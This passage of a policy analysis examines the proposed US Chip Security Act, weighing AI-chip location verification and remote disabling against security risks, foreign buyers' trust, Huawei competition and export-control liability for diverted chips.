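Supporters add that location checks would use features the chips already have. Cloud companies already use the chips' attestation function to assure customers that nobody has tampered with the machines. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the key needed for location checks is already inside the processors. Nvidia also holds the keys for signing firmware, and anyone who trusts the company with those keys already trusts it with far more power than a location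 check would give it.

That is a fair reply to the claim that location checks would create an unprecedented danger, but the checks can still add new risks. Firmware updates are occasional, and an administrator decides when to install them, whereas a location service has to answer outside messages week after week, including on machines whose owners might otherwise have kept them off outside networks.

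### New code, location records and wider powers

A software update could introduce new software vulnerabilities, even if it would introduce "no new hardware vulnerabilities", as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says. Any program that accepts network messages can contain mistakes, and monitoring agents often need extensive permissions to read a machine's sensors. Nvidia describes its own agent as read-only, but that description covers only normal operation, not what an intruder could do after taking the agent over. The added risk is probably small for operators who already run similar monitoring tools, and larger for those who have deliberately isolated their machines.

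Isolated sites could avoid the new code because the bill also accepts inspections, or certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips. A military contractor, for example, could admit an inspector and leave its machines disconnected.

A register of chip locations would be a target even if the software had no flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy worries that hostile states could learn where the United States and its allies keep the chips that run sensitive systems. Large data centres are seldom secret, since they are visible from the air and need planning permission and a lot of electricity. The number and type of chips inside are less obvious and would interest a rival. A verifier can reduce the risk by recording only whether each chip passed the location check and deleting the raw timings, although it would still need a list of which chips belong where.

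The most persuasive objection to location checks is that governments may later add location limits, which slow or stop a chip outside its permitted area. A limit needs the same signed replies and landmark servers as a check. Once thousands of operators have enrolled their chips, much of what a limit requires is in place, and a vendor could supply most of the rest in a firmware update.

Some legislators already want to go further. In 2025 Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he was planning a bill to track chips and prevent them from starting up without a proper licence. The Senate version of the Chip Security Act directed the Commerce and Defense departments to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy concludes that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch, but this is an exaggeration because the provision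 only calls for a study. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster said in November 2026 that he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year, under which a GPU would need a licence that is verified before it could connect.

Within a year, Nvidia also turned its own optional maintenance software into a source of evidence for US audits, and it didn't need to add a hidden function to do so. A customer who installed the software to watch for overheating could reasonably feel that the terms had changed.

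Vendors therefore have good reason to suspect that a location rule might lead to a disabling rule. But that suspicion doesn't justify refusing the location rule, since Congress could pass Foster's licensing bill with or without it. The decision on location may come soon. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved attaching the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Faisal writes that the act would let Commerce require inventory monitoring instead of location tracking.

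### Safeguards and the premises they answer

A vendor can answer the secrecy part of Reber's case by publishing the source code of its location software, so that customers and researchers can check that it sends only what the vendor claims. They also need a way to confirm that the program on their machines was built from that code. Nvidia has published the code of its Fleet Intelligence agent, but people can't tell from it what happens to the data after Nvidia receives it. Nvidia says it will gather anonymous fault data from all its customers' machines to train models that predict failures. This is a sensible use, but customers have to take the company's word for what else it does with the data.

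An outside audit addresses the claim that attackers will find a flaw, because it gives friendly researchers a chance to find it first. For example, the NSA let an outsider experiment with its Clipper hardware and publish the results, and he found a basic mistake by using the card's standard functions. If he had found it before the launch, the designers could have used a longer checksum. With 64 bits instead of 16, a user would have needed about 18 billion billion attempts to get past it. An audit would also meet part of the industry's complaint. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its president, John Neuffer, objects to "complex, costly, and unproven security features", and independent testing would address the concern that they are unproven. No audit is guaranteed to find every flaw, so vendors would also need to repair the software for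 as long as the chips remain in use.

If owners run the agent themselves, they have authorised it and can remove it, so it lacks two of the features of a backdoor. They can also put it behind their own firewall, limit its permissions and shut it down at once if someone discovers a flaw. But dishonest owners can shut it down too, so someone has to follow up when a machine stops reporting.

A narrow function limits the damage that a flaw can cause to infrastructure worldwide. The safest location function would accept a random number, return a signature and do nothing else. An attacker who broke into the landmark servers could then falsify results or send too many requests, but the servers would have no command for stopping a chip. A narrow function is also easier to audit because it has less code.

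None of this prevents a later government from demanding more. A vendor could make any resulting firmware change harder to hide by publishing a record of every version it signs, so that outsiders could notice a new one and ask what it does. Congress could also require a separate law before anyone uses the location system to restrict a chip, though a later Congress could repeal that requirement.

These safeguards are much less effective for remote disabling. Publishing the stop function's code, having it audited and dividing its key among several parties each make misuse less likely. But designers cannot limit the function enough to make it harmless, because its purpose is to stop the chip, and letting the owner remove it would make it useless against smugglers.

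## Whether buyers abroad would still trust and buy the chips

Even if a location check is safe, foreign buyers may doubt that it is, or may distrust American suppliers for other reasons. When the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, it warned that rushing the bill could undermine "global trust in American semiconductor technologies". "Trust" here covers several worries, and engineers can do far more about some than others.

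### Three kinds of trust

Suppose a ministry in Malaysia is choosing accelerators for a government data centre. It might ask three things about an American chip:

- Can outsiders break into it?
- Will the vendor misuse its own access?
- Could the US government force the vendor to act against the ministry?

Technical safeguards such as published source code, outside audits and firewalls do much to prevent outsiders from gaining access, and the vendor has a strong incentive to fix any known flaw.

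The same safeguards only partly prevent misuse by the vendor, because they don't cover data on Nvidia's own servers or show how the company would behave in a dispute over payment. On those points, the ministry would have to rely on its contract and on Nvidia's wish to sell it more chips.

An order from Washington is much harder to guard against, because an honest vendor would still have to obey it. In May 2025 the Commerce Department told the main suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling to China. That order alone, without a hidden switch, led Synopsys, one of those suppliers, to halt its sales and services there until the department lifted the restriction about five weeks later.

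The best technical protection against government orders to disable a buyer's chips is to build the chips without a remote stop command, since officials cannot make a vendor send a command that the chip doesn't recognise. Washington could still cut off updates, spare parts and the next generation of chips, but it can already do that to any buyer of American chips. A location check adds little to this leverage, while remote disabling adds much more because it would let officials stop machines that the buyer already owns.

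Britain's experience with Huawei shows the limits of inspecting foreign equipment. From 2010 a centre in England examined the Chinese company's telecoms equipment for the British authorities. In 2019 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance because of poor engineering, which British officials did not blame on interference by the Chinese state. A year later the government ordered the removal of Huawei equipment from the country's 5G networks by the end of 2027. It acted after new US sanctions had cut Huawei off from its usual chip suppliers, which made its future equipment harder to assess, a problem that inspection could not have prevented.

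A government may fear the control that even a domestic supplier has over its product. In September 2026 a US appeals court upheld, by two votes to one, the Pentagon's designation of the AI company Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The case was about AI models and limits on their military use, so the comparison with chips is loose. But if the Pentagon worries about an American company's control over its product, a foreign defence ministry can reasonably worry about Nvidia's control over its chips.

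### What buyers mean by sovereignty

The vendors' market argument has four premises:

1. Foreign buyers value freedom from foreign control.
2. They can get suitable chips elsewhere, or soon will be able to.
3. Tracking or remote disabling would push them to do so.
4. The loss to the United States would exceed the gain in security.

There is good evidence for the first premise, some of the best from Malaysia. In September 2026 its government was considering Huawei's Ascend 910C chips for a national AI project run by state-linked Telekom Malaysia. The project is meant to keep sensitive government data under Malaysian control. If Malaysia chose the chips, it would be the first foreign government known to have picked Chinese accelerators over American ones, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*.

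The Trump administration objected. In late October Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim to ask for American participation, and Malaysia now plans two separate systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026). The United States offered $50 million towards the American system, which an IBM-led group that includes Nvidia would supply, according to 凤凰网's account of the same story, *马来西亚拟建两套主权AI系统* (2026). Malaysian officials are still deciding which data each system would hold.

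Malaysia evidently cares about controlling its data, but none of these accounts gives chip tracking as a reason for considering Huawei. Its government accepts both American and Chinese systems, so it seems more interested in avoiding dependence on one country than in excluding the United States.

Europeans worry mostly about what the US government could make American companies do. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court. The next month a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry, under oath, that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's consent, though he said this had not happened.

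The European Union has since proposed its own sovereignty rules in a Cloud and AI Development Act, and the US Chamber of Commerce objects to them. Heiber, Torres and Bradley (2026) warn in *Europe's Tech Sovereignty Gamble*, written for the Chamber, that the act could sideline trusted American suppliers, raise costs and slow innovation. If they are right, American companies could lose European business whether or not Congress requires location checks.

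Europeans who want digital sovereignty still buy American AI chips. In June 2025 the French AI company Mistral announced a cloud service that would run on 18,000 Nvidia chips, and presented it as a European alternative to the large American providers. European buyers tend to care most about who operates the data centre and whose law governs the data, and have so far been willing to use chips designed abroad.

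Gulf buyers have gone further in accepting American conditions. In December 2023 Peng Xiao, chief executive of the Emirati AI company G42, told the Financial Times that his company was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners because "we cannot work with both sides." G42 was giving up some freedom of choice to get better technology. The first premise is true, but buyers will trade some independence for performance, money or access.

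### Huawei's chips

A buyer who wants to avoid US tracking rules has Huawei as the main alternative to Nvidia. AMD is also American, so the same rules would cover its chips.

The Ascend 910C performs roughly 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about four-fifths as many as Nvidia's H200 and well under half as many as a Blackwell chip. Huawei can partly make up for this by linking more chips together. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's system of 384 Ascend chips was faster overall than Nvidia's system of 72 Blackwell chips, but used about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same work. A government office running a chatbot on confidential files could tolerate the extra electricity use, but a cloud company that competes on price would find it much harder to accept.

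Supply may be a bigger problem than speed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* says Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips a year, while Chinese buyers wanted an estimated 1.8 million of Nvidia's H20 chips. These figures are old and come from a group that wants the bill to pass. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Even so, foreign buyers have to compete with Chinese companies for those chips.

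That competition is increasing. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic alternatives, according to Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026). They are doing so because the US has restricted remote access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which had been an important workaround for them. US policy is driving these customers away by denying them computing power, and a location check would not change that.

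Huawei is nevertheless looking for customers abroad. Сизов (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* that Huawei is competing to build an AI data centre for Egypt's government, which led the Trump administration to work on a rival bid. The second premise already holds for a medium-sized government project. It is much weaker for a buyer who wants tens of thousands of the fastest chips within a year, though that could change if Huawei's factories keep expanding.

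### The H20 affair

Events in China in 2025 are the closest thing to a test of whether enforcement drives buyers away. Nvidia had designed the H20, a slower chip, to comply with US limits on sales to China. In April the US government required a licence even for the H20, which stopped sales. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences.

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 and hand over documents. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. Its announcement gave no technical evidence of a backdoor.

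Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and Reber's blog post followed on 5 August. Five days later a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster called the H20 unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment. Bloomberg then reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. Reuters reported that week that officials had asked large internet companies why they needed the H20 when they could buy from domestic suppliers. By late August Nvidia had told some of its suppliers to pause work on the chip.

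Nvidia's accounts show how far sales fell, and when:

| Period | H20 sales to customers in China |
| --- | --- |
| February–April 2025 | about $4.6 billion |
| May–July 2025 | none |
| August–October 2025 | about $50 million |

(Nvidia's quarters end in the last week of the month, and the first and third figures are its totals for the chip.)

The American licence requirement had therefore stopped sales before the Chinese regulator said anything. Beijing's intervention mattered in the third period. Nvidia had said in August that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter if geopolitical problems eased. If that estimate was realistic, the remaining problems cost it most of that amount, although not all of them came from Beijing.

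Beijing may have reacted as it did because it had found a real mechanism in the chip, because it feared the one Congress was proposing, or because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

The first explanation has the least support, since the regulator published no evidence. The proposal clearly played some part, because the regulator mentioned it. Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act only in May, and it gave Beijing a public reason that other countries might find plausible. Nvidia could deny that its chips had a backdoor, but it couldn't promise that Congress would never require tracking.

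Industrial policy explains more of what happened than concern about backdoors does. Officials wanted to know why companies weren't buying domestic chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November Reuters reported that Beijing had ordered new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. National pride may also have mattered. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders had taken offence at Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remark in July that the United States was not selling China even its third-best chips.

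Beijing then partly changed course. In January 2026 it let three of China's largest technology companies buy the H200, a much faster Nvidia chip, as it tried to balance its need for AI computing against support for domestic producers, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Washington Examiner. The Chip Security Act was still before Congress, so if fear of American tracking had been the main reason to refuse the H20, it should have applied to the H200 as well. The reversal suggests that this fear was not decisive, though it may still have been sincere, since Beijing might have tolerated the risk in commercial data centres but not in government ones.

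China is also a poor guide to how Malaysia or France would react. The export controls target China, which has its own chip industry to protect and a government that can tell private companies what to buy. The H20 affair does show that a hostile government can use even a proposal against a vendor, but dropping the bill now would not undo that harm.

### Would tracking drive other buyers away?

The whole argument depends on the third premise, but that premise has the least evidence. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association with 80 member companies, makes the fullest case for it. In a letter to congressional leaders, ITI (2025) said there were "strong indications" that the bill would let Chinese chipmakers advertise their products as "tracking-free", but it did not name any buyer that had threatened to switch or any order that an American company had lost.

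Before a House committee considered the bill in March 2026, Mike Flynn of ITI pointed to countries that were replacing American software with open-source alternatives or banning some of it from government use. In ITI's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, he accepted that companies can have good commercial reasons to verify location, and called foreign concerns about American technology "unfounded". But he objected to a government mandate because he thought it would look like deepening US control. The committee approved the bill 42 to 0.

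Flynn's point is serious, because a vendor can lose a sale to an unfounded fear as easily as to a well-founded one. But his examples concern software that governments can replace fairly cheaply, often with free programs. Replacing an accelerator means buying a slower one and rewriting some of the programs that run on it. ITI itself describes the choice as between faster American chips and Chinese chips that buyers may see as more private. A worried buyer who chose a "tracking-free" chip would also depend on a Chinese vendor and on what Beijing might order that vendor to do.

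Flynn has a better objection to a provision in a later version of the bill that raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which would check what kind of work a chip is doing. A bank in Jakarta might accept the US government knowing where its servers are, but it would have good reason to object to reports about the jobs it runs on them. Congress could remove much of this worry by limiting the mandate to location verification.

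Nvidia's new rule that neoclouds outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence will provide better evidence than anyone has now. If those companies' orders fall behind those of similar buyers the rule doesn't cover, the vendors' fears will look justified. Malaysia's plan to include an American system became public nine days after Nvidia announced the rule. That is mildly reassuring, but the diplomacy began before the announcement, the US government was offering money, and a government project may not count as a neocloud.

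The third premise is much easier to believe about remote disabling than about a location check alone, which carries no risk of a remote shutdown. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 2% chance each year that a political dispute will lead Washington to shut down the buyer's chips. Over five years the chance is nearly 10% (1 − 0.98⁵), and the buyer could lose the use of a data centre worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Many buyers would want a large discount to accept that risk, and a government might refuse at any price.

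### Lost sales against smuggled chips

Vendors also have to show that the lost sales would matter more than the smuggling that enforcement prevents. Nvidia's revenue from China is a useful starting point, because it shows what happened to the company when it lost ground in a large market:

| Financial year ending in January | Revenue from China, including Hong Kong | Share of Nvidia's total revenue |
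| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% |

China's share of Nvidia's revenue kept falling after the first restrictions in October 2022, but only because sales elsewhere grew even faster. By October 2025 Huang was saying that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had gone from 95% to zero. Nvidia could lose that business and keep growing because demand for its chips exceeded supply, so a chip that one customer didn't buy could usually go to another. While that lasts, losing a few foreign buyers would cost Nvidia less than the size of their orders suggests.

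If tracking alone led foreign buyers to replace 60,000 Nvidia chips a year with Huawei's, Nvidia would lose roughly $2 billion a year at $34,000 a chip, or 1.6% of its revenue in the year to January 2025. Those 60,000 chips would be a tenth of Huawei's planned 2026 output of the 910C. Attributing all the lost sales to tracking is generous to the vendors' argument, since Malaysia was considering Huawei without any tracking mandate.

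On the other side, the estimate that CSET and Tavenner report comes to about 225,000 smuggled chips a year. If location verification stopped a quarter of them, it would keep some 56,000 chips a year out of China. While Huawei's production is limited, its exports would also leave fewer chips for data centres in China. In this example both effects reduce the computing power available in China, so the fourth premise fails in the short run.

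The long-term effect is less clear. Huawei would earn money for research, and foreign programmers would learn to write software for its chips, making later sales easier. ITI worries about this more than about any single order, but the calculation leaves it out, and nobody has put a convincing figure on it. It could eventually outweigh the gain from a location check that catches few smugglers, though vendors would have to show that the check itself, rather than US export policy as a whole, had driven the buyers away.

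ITI would rather BIS get more money and staff, and it supported a proposed $122 million increase in the agency's budget. More inspectors would help and would alarm fewer buyers than a mandate on every chip, but they would still need the leads that location checks provide.

### Sales that verification could make possible

Supporters of the Chip Security Act think it would increase exports. Without verification, they argue, BIS has to choose between restricting sales, which sends buyers to Chinese suppliers, and approving more sales, which helps smugglers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects BIS to approve more exports if it can check where the chips are. Two of the bill's lead sponsors also wrote to Lutnick in March 2026 that new ways of preventing diversion would "open new markets" for American companies (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026).

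In June 2026 six companies that specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill. They predicted "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). The signatories would profit from a mandate, because vendors and data centres would need services like theirs, so their forecast deserves the same caution as the vendors' forecast of lost sales. One of them, GeoComply, checks users' locations for companies such as the BBC and the betting firm FanDuel. It had already published a paper with the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, urging Congress to pass the bill.

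Chip sales to the Gulf offer some independent evidence that some large buyers will accept American oversight to get American chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, on condition that they meet strict security and reporting requirements. Both companies accepted. The department might have approved the sales for diplomatic reasons anyway, and reporting requirements are broader than a location check. Still, these were real orders for tens of thousands of chips, which is stronger evidence than either side usually has.

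However, a law requiring vendors to verify location doesn't require BIS to approve anything in return. Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, and BIS still introduced its new licence requirement for five countries that November. If buyers accept tracking and still wait just as long for a licence, they will have taken on a burden for nothing, and the vendors' warnings about trust will look more credible.

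How many buyers a vendor can lose over verification without selling less overall depends on how many more sales BIS approves because of it. Suppose companies in one country want to buy $1 billion of chips a year, and BIS would approve $700 million without verification and $850 million with it. Vendors would sell more with verification as long as the buyers who refused it accounted for less than about 18% of the approved sales (1 − 700/850). If verification raised approvals only to $720 million, the limit would be under 3%. BIS could settle much of this dispute by publishing how many applications it refuses or delays because it fears diversion, and how many of those it would approve if it could verify where the chips were.

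## Who is liable when a chip is diverted or wrongly disabled

A quicker licence would not settle who is responsible if the chips are later diverted to, say, Shenzhen, or who pays if a lawful owner's machine is disabled by mistake. US export law largely determines who is liable for diverted chips. No court has ruled on a wrongly disabled AI chip, so the closest comparisons are cases about locked business software, crashed airline computers and seized medicines.

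### What counts as knowledge

Many duties under the EAR depend on what a company knew. The regulations define knowledge to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning others. Export Law Blog points out that the definition doesn't settle when a company knows something, or whether one employee's knowledge counts as the company's.

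The definition also gives no percentage for "high probability". BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed to replace that phrase with "more likely than not" and add a test of what a reasonable person would have known. The old wording is still in force, so the threshold remains a matter of judgement.

Under the "Know Your Customer" guidance from BIS, a seller that sees no warning signs has "no affirmative duty" to check what the customer tells it. Once a red flag appears, the seller must ask about the use, the user and the destination. If it can't explain the red flag, it should drop the sale or give BIS the facts and wait. Red flags include a customer with little business background, a customer that declines routine installation, and an order for advanced computing equipment whose final owner is uncertain. BIS adds that an employee's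 knowledge "can be imputed to a firm", and that a policy of avoiding bad news will usually make a penalty worse. The guidance does not change the regulations, but it is a good indication of what BIS would argue.

BIS can fine a company that broke the rules without knowing it. A federal appeals court accepted this in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), under an earlier export statute, and the current civil penalty doesn't require intent either. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporter Penalized for Shipments to Restricted Chinese Entity* describes the case of GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer that sent 74 unlicensed shipments to a blacklisted company because a data-entry error had kept the recipient out of its screening system. GlobalFoundries reported the mistake itself and paid a fine of $500,000, less than 1.5% of the legal maximum, on shipments worth $17.1 million.

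Criminal liability requires more, because the statute, which Casemine reproduces, punishes a person who "willfully" commits a violation. Courts generally take this to mean that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. Deliberate ignorance can substitute for knowledge of the facts. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required proof that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

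The criminal maximum is $1 million and 20 years in prison for each violation. The civil maximum is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*. The $374,474 figure was set in 2025 and still applies because the government made no inflation adjustment for 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*. For the $510 million of servers in the Supermicro case, the civil maximum would be just over $1 billion. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which would hurt a chip vendor far more than most fines.

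BIS sometimes imposes the maximum fine. In February 2026, the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of its unlawful exports to China (Mondaq, *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*, 2026). That month, BIS's head of enforcement still testified that the available fines were inadequate (Commerce Department, 2026). A bill in Congress, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, would raise the civil maximum to $1.2 million or four times the transaction value. A House committee approved it 44 to 0 in April (WTFVote, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*).

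### A chip sold twice and then diverted

Suppose an American vendor sells accelerators to a server maker in Texas, which exports the finished servers to a distributor in Malaysia. The distributor sells them to a shell company there, which ships them to China.

| Company | What it did | Likely position under the EAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor | Sold chips inside the United States | No violation unless it knew, or was aware of a high probability, that someone would divert them |
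| Server maker | Exported servers to Malaysia | Liable without intent if it lacked a required licence, otherwise liable only if it had knowledge |
| Distributor | Transferred servers within Malaysia | The same |
| Shell company | Re-exported servers to China without a licence | Liable whatever it knew, though BIS may never collect |

Civil liability without intent applies to a company's own unlicensed transactions, so it doesn't make a vendor answerable for everything that happens to its chips. BIS also prohibits "causing, aiding, or abetting" someone else's violation, in a clause with no express knowledge requirement. BIS could argue that an innocent vendor "caused" an illegal re-export by supplying the chips, but that would be a strained reading, and no court has applied the clause to a chip vendor two sales removed from the violation.

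The vendor's original sale stays lawful after it learns of the diversion, but BIS forbids anyone to sell, finance or "otherwise service" an item with knowledge of a violation connected with it. The vendor could not repair the diverted server or send spare parts. A firmware update for that particular machine would probably count as a service too. Even continuing to monitor the machine through Fleet Intelligence might count, so a vendor that wanted to help investigators this way should ask BIS for permission first.

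The knowledge standard is hard to apply to a real customer such as Megaspeed. Megaspeed was a cloud company with no customers and no experience running data centres, which matches BIS's red flag about business background almost word for word. Nvidia therefore had a duty to inquire, but whether it inquired well enough is unresolved. Even if Huang's testimony about what Nvidia believed is true, it may not satisfy the EAR, because a company can be aware that diversion is highly probable without believing that it has happened.

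But the awareness has to concern a particular transaction. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) reports that in the financial year ending in January 2025, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for $23.7 billion, 18% of its revenue, although shipments there accounted for less than 2%. Nvidia explained that customers centralised their invoicing in Singapore. The figures prove that the company knew most of these products went elsewhere and had good reason to ask where, but not that it knew any given order was bound for China.

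Nobody has charged Nvidia. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who told Reuters that prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness.

Settlements are the best evidence that BIS will use the "high probability" part of the definition. In July 2025 the chip-design software company Cadence agreed to a $140 million resolution over exports to China. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) explains that BIS's part of the resolution was based on what the company had "reason to know" as well as what it actually knew. BIS also fined Exyte Management $1.5 million for failing to prevent in-country transfers to blacklisted companies,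 according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. Because both companies settled, no judge ruled on BIS's reading of the rules.

### Why a vendor might prefer not to look

A vendor that tracks its chips will receive warnings it would not otherwise get, and each one can be evidence that it knew of a violation. In a case against Unisol, BIS concluded that the seller knew its camera sales were illegal because another company had notified it. GW Thompson Law notes that the charging letter doesn't address whether anyone at Unisol had read the message. On that reasoning, a vendor could face liability over an alert that no one read.

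An alert does not always amount to knowledge. If about a third of alerts are false, as in the earlier example, each has about a two-in-three chance of being right, which BIS might well call a high probability. If 85% are false, a single alert is little more than a red flag that calls for inquiry. A vendor would be wise to record how often its alerts prove correct, since that record affects whether the next alert counts as knowledge.

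BIS tells companies not to "cut off the flow of information" that reaches them in the normal course of business, but this only partly removes a vendor's incentive to avoid learning about diversion. A vendor that built a tracking tool and then switched it off in Malaysia would look much worse than one that never built a tool, because the latter has not cut off any information. Nvidia would therefore take a greater legal risk by abandoning Fleet Intelligence now than a competitor that has no such tool takes by continuing without one.

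A vendor can have a financial incentive not to check whether a customer is a smuggler. Suppose a customer wants $100 million of chips, on which the vendor would make $60 million, and there is a 10% chance that the customer is a smuggler. A thorough check costs $1 million and always identifies a smuggler. The expected cost of checking is $7 million, which is the $1 million plus a 10% chance of losing the $60 million. A vendor that doesn't check risks a $200 million civil penalty, but only if the customer is a smuggler and BIS can prove that the vendor ignored the signs. Not checking is cheaper unless BIS could prove this in more than 35% of the cases where the customer is a smuggler (7 ÷ (0.1 × 200)).

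The proposed increase to four times the transaction value would halve that figure to 17.5%. A chip shortage would lower it further. If the vendor can sell the same chips to someone else at the same price, it loses no money by refusing the smuggler, and checking is profitable as long as BIS would succeed in more than 5% of cases. Vendors should therefore have little incentive to avoid checking while demand exceeds supply, as it has in recent years, and a much stronger one in a slump.

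### A duty to look, a safe harbour and a duty to report

A legal duty to investigate deals with the problem most directly, because a company that should have found out can't plead ignorance. BIS has come close to imposing one on banks, which see payments but seldom see the goods. It told banks not to "willfully self-blind", according to MassPoint, and Davis Polk reads the guidance as creating an affirmative duty to investigate and screen. A vendor with location data has more information about the goods than a bank does. But a vendor that fears penalties may refuse to sell to any young cloud company in South-East Asia, honest or not. Limiting the duty to defined checks on large orders would reduce that risk.

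BIS can also inform a company of a risk so that it can no longer claim ignorance. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes how BIS used its May 2025 guidance to tell industry what it knew about certain Huawei chips. BIS could do the same with a list of suspect buyers, giving every vendor that received it the same warning at the same time.

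A safe harbour would protect a company that looked, found a problem and reported it promptly. Companies that disclose their own violations already get a discount. BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) revised the starting points for penalties, which on a $100 million transaction come to:

| | Company disclosed the violation | Company did not disclose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary case | Up to $50 million | Up to $100 million |
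| Egregious case | Up to $100 million | Up to $200 million |

That gives vendors a real incentive to disclose their own violations, but a vendor that discovers a customer's smuggling may have none to disclose. It mainly needs assurance that BIS won't use the report to argue that the vendor should have known earlier. The 2004 proposal included a safe harbour, but BIS never adopted it. A new safe harbour could cover sales made before the report and exclude anyone who took part in the diversion or kept selling afterwards.

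A safe harbour doesn't compensate a vendor for losing a customer. In the example above, the vendor that checked stopped selling, so it faced no penalty. Its $7 million cost was the check plus the lost profit, and immunity would reduce neither. A safe harbour therefore helps vendors that already have tracking data, but gives others little reason to start collecting it.

Congress could instead require vendors to report missing chips whether or not anyone was at fault. Banks have a similar duty to report suspicious transactions, and federal law protects them from being sued over the reports. They filed about 4.6 million in the 2023 financial year, partly because failing to report can cost them far more than reporting needlessly. BIS has far too few staff to read that many reports, so the vendors' duty would need a threshold, such as 50 chips missing from one site for two weeks.

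A duty to report also achieves little without a duty to check. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse images that they know about, but doesn't require them to search for any. Services that search send many reports, but others can lawfully avoid reporting by not searching. The most convincing arrangement for chips combines a defined duty to check large buyers, a duty to report what the checks find, and a narrow safe harbour for the report itself. The Chip Security Act contains a reporting duty but no safe harbour.

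### When a lawful owner's machine is shut down

Suppose instead that a faulty location check leads the vendor to disable chips that were in a permitted location. A cloud company loses the use of 2,000 accelerators for a week, worth about $670,000 in rent at $2 an hour each. A hospital loses the server that analyses its scans.

The hospital and the cloud company could look first to contract law, but both may lack a contract with the vendor. The hospital probably bought its server from a reseller, so its claim for breach of contract or warranty is against the reseller. The reseller would then have to recover the money from its own supplier. American sales law also lets businesses exclude liability for lost profits and other knock-on losses, unless the exclusion is unconscionable. A typical contract might leave the cloud company with a refund or a credit for the lost week, but no compensation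 for the customers it lost.

Courts have looked at remote shutdowns in disputes over unpaid bills. In 1990 the software company Logisticon disabled the programs that ran Revlon's warehouses, which halted the cosmetics company's shipments for about three days. Revlon sued, and the two settled without a ruling. In 1992, in *American Computer Trust Leasing v. Jack Farewell Implement*, a federal appeals court upheld a decision in favour of a company that had deactivated a farm-equipment dealer's software, as their contract allowed, after the dealer stopped paying. These disputes suggest that a clear contract clause protects whoever disables a machine. But a clause that allows a vendor to disable smuggled chips would not obviously protect it if it disabled other chips by mistake.

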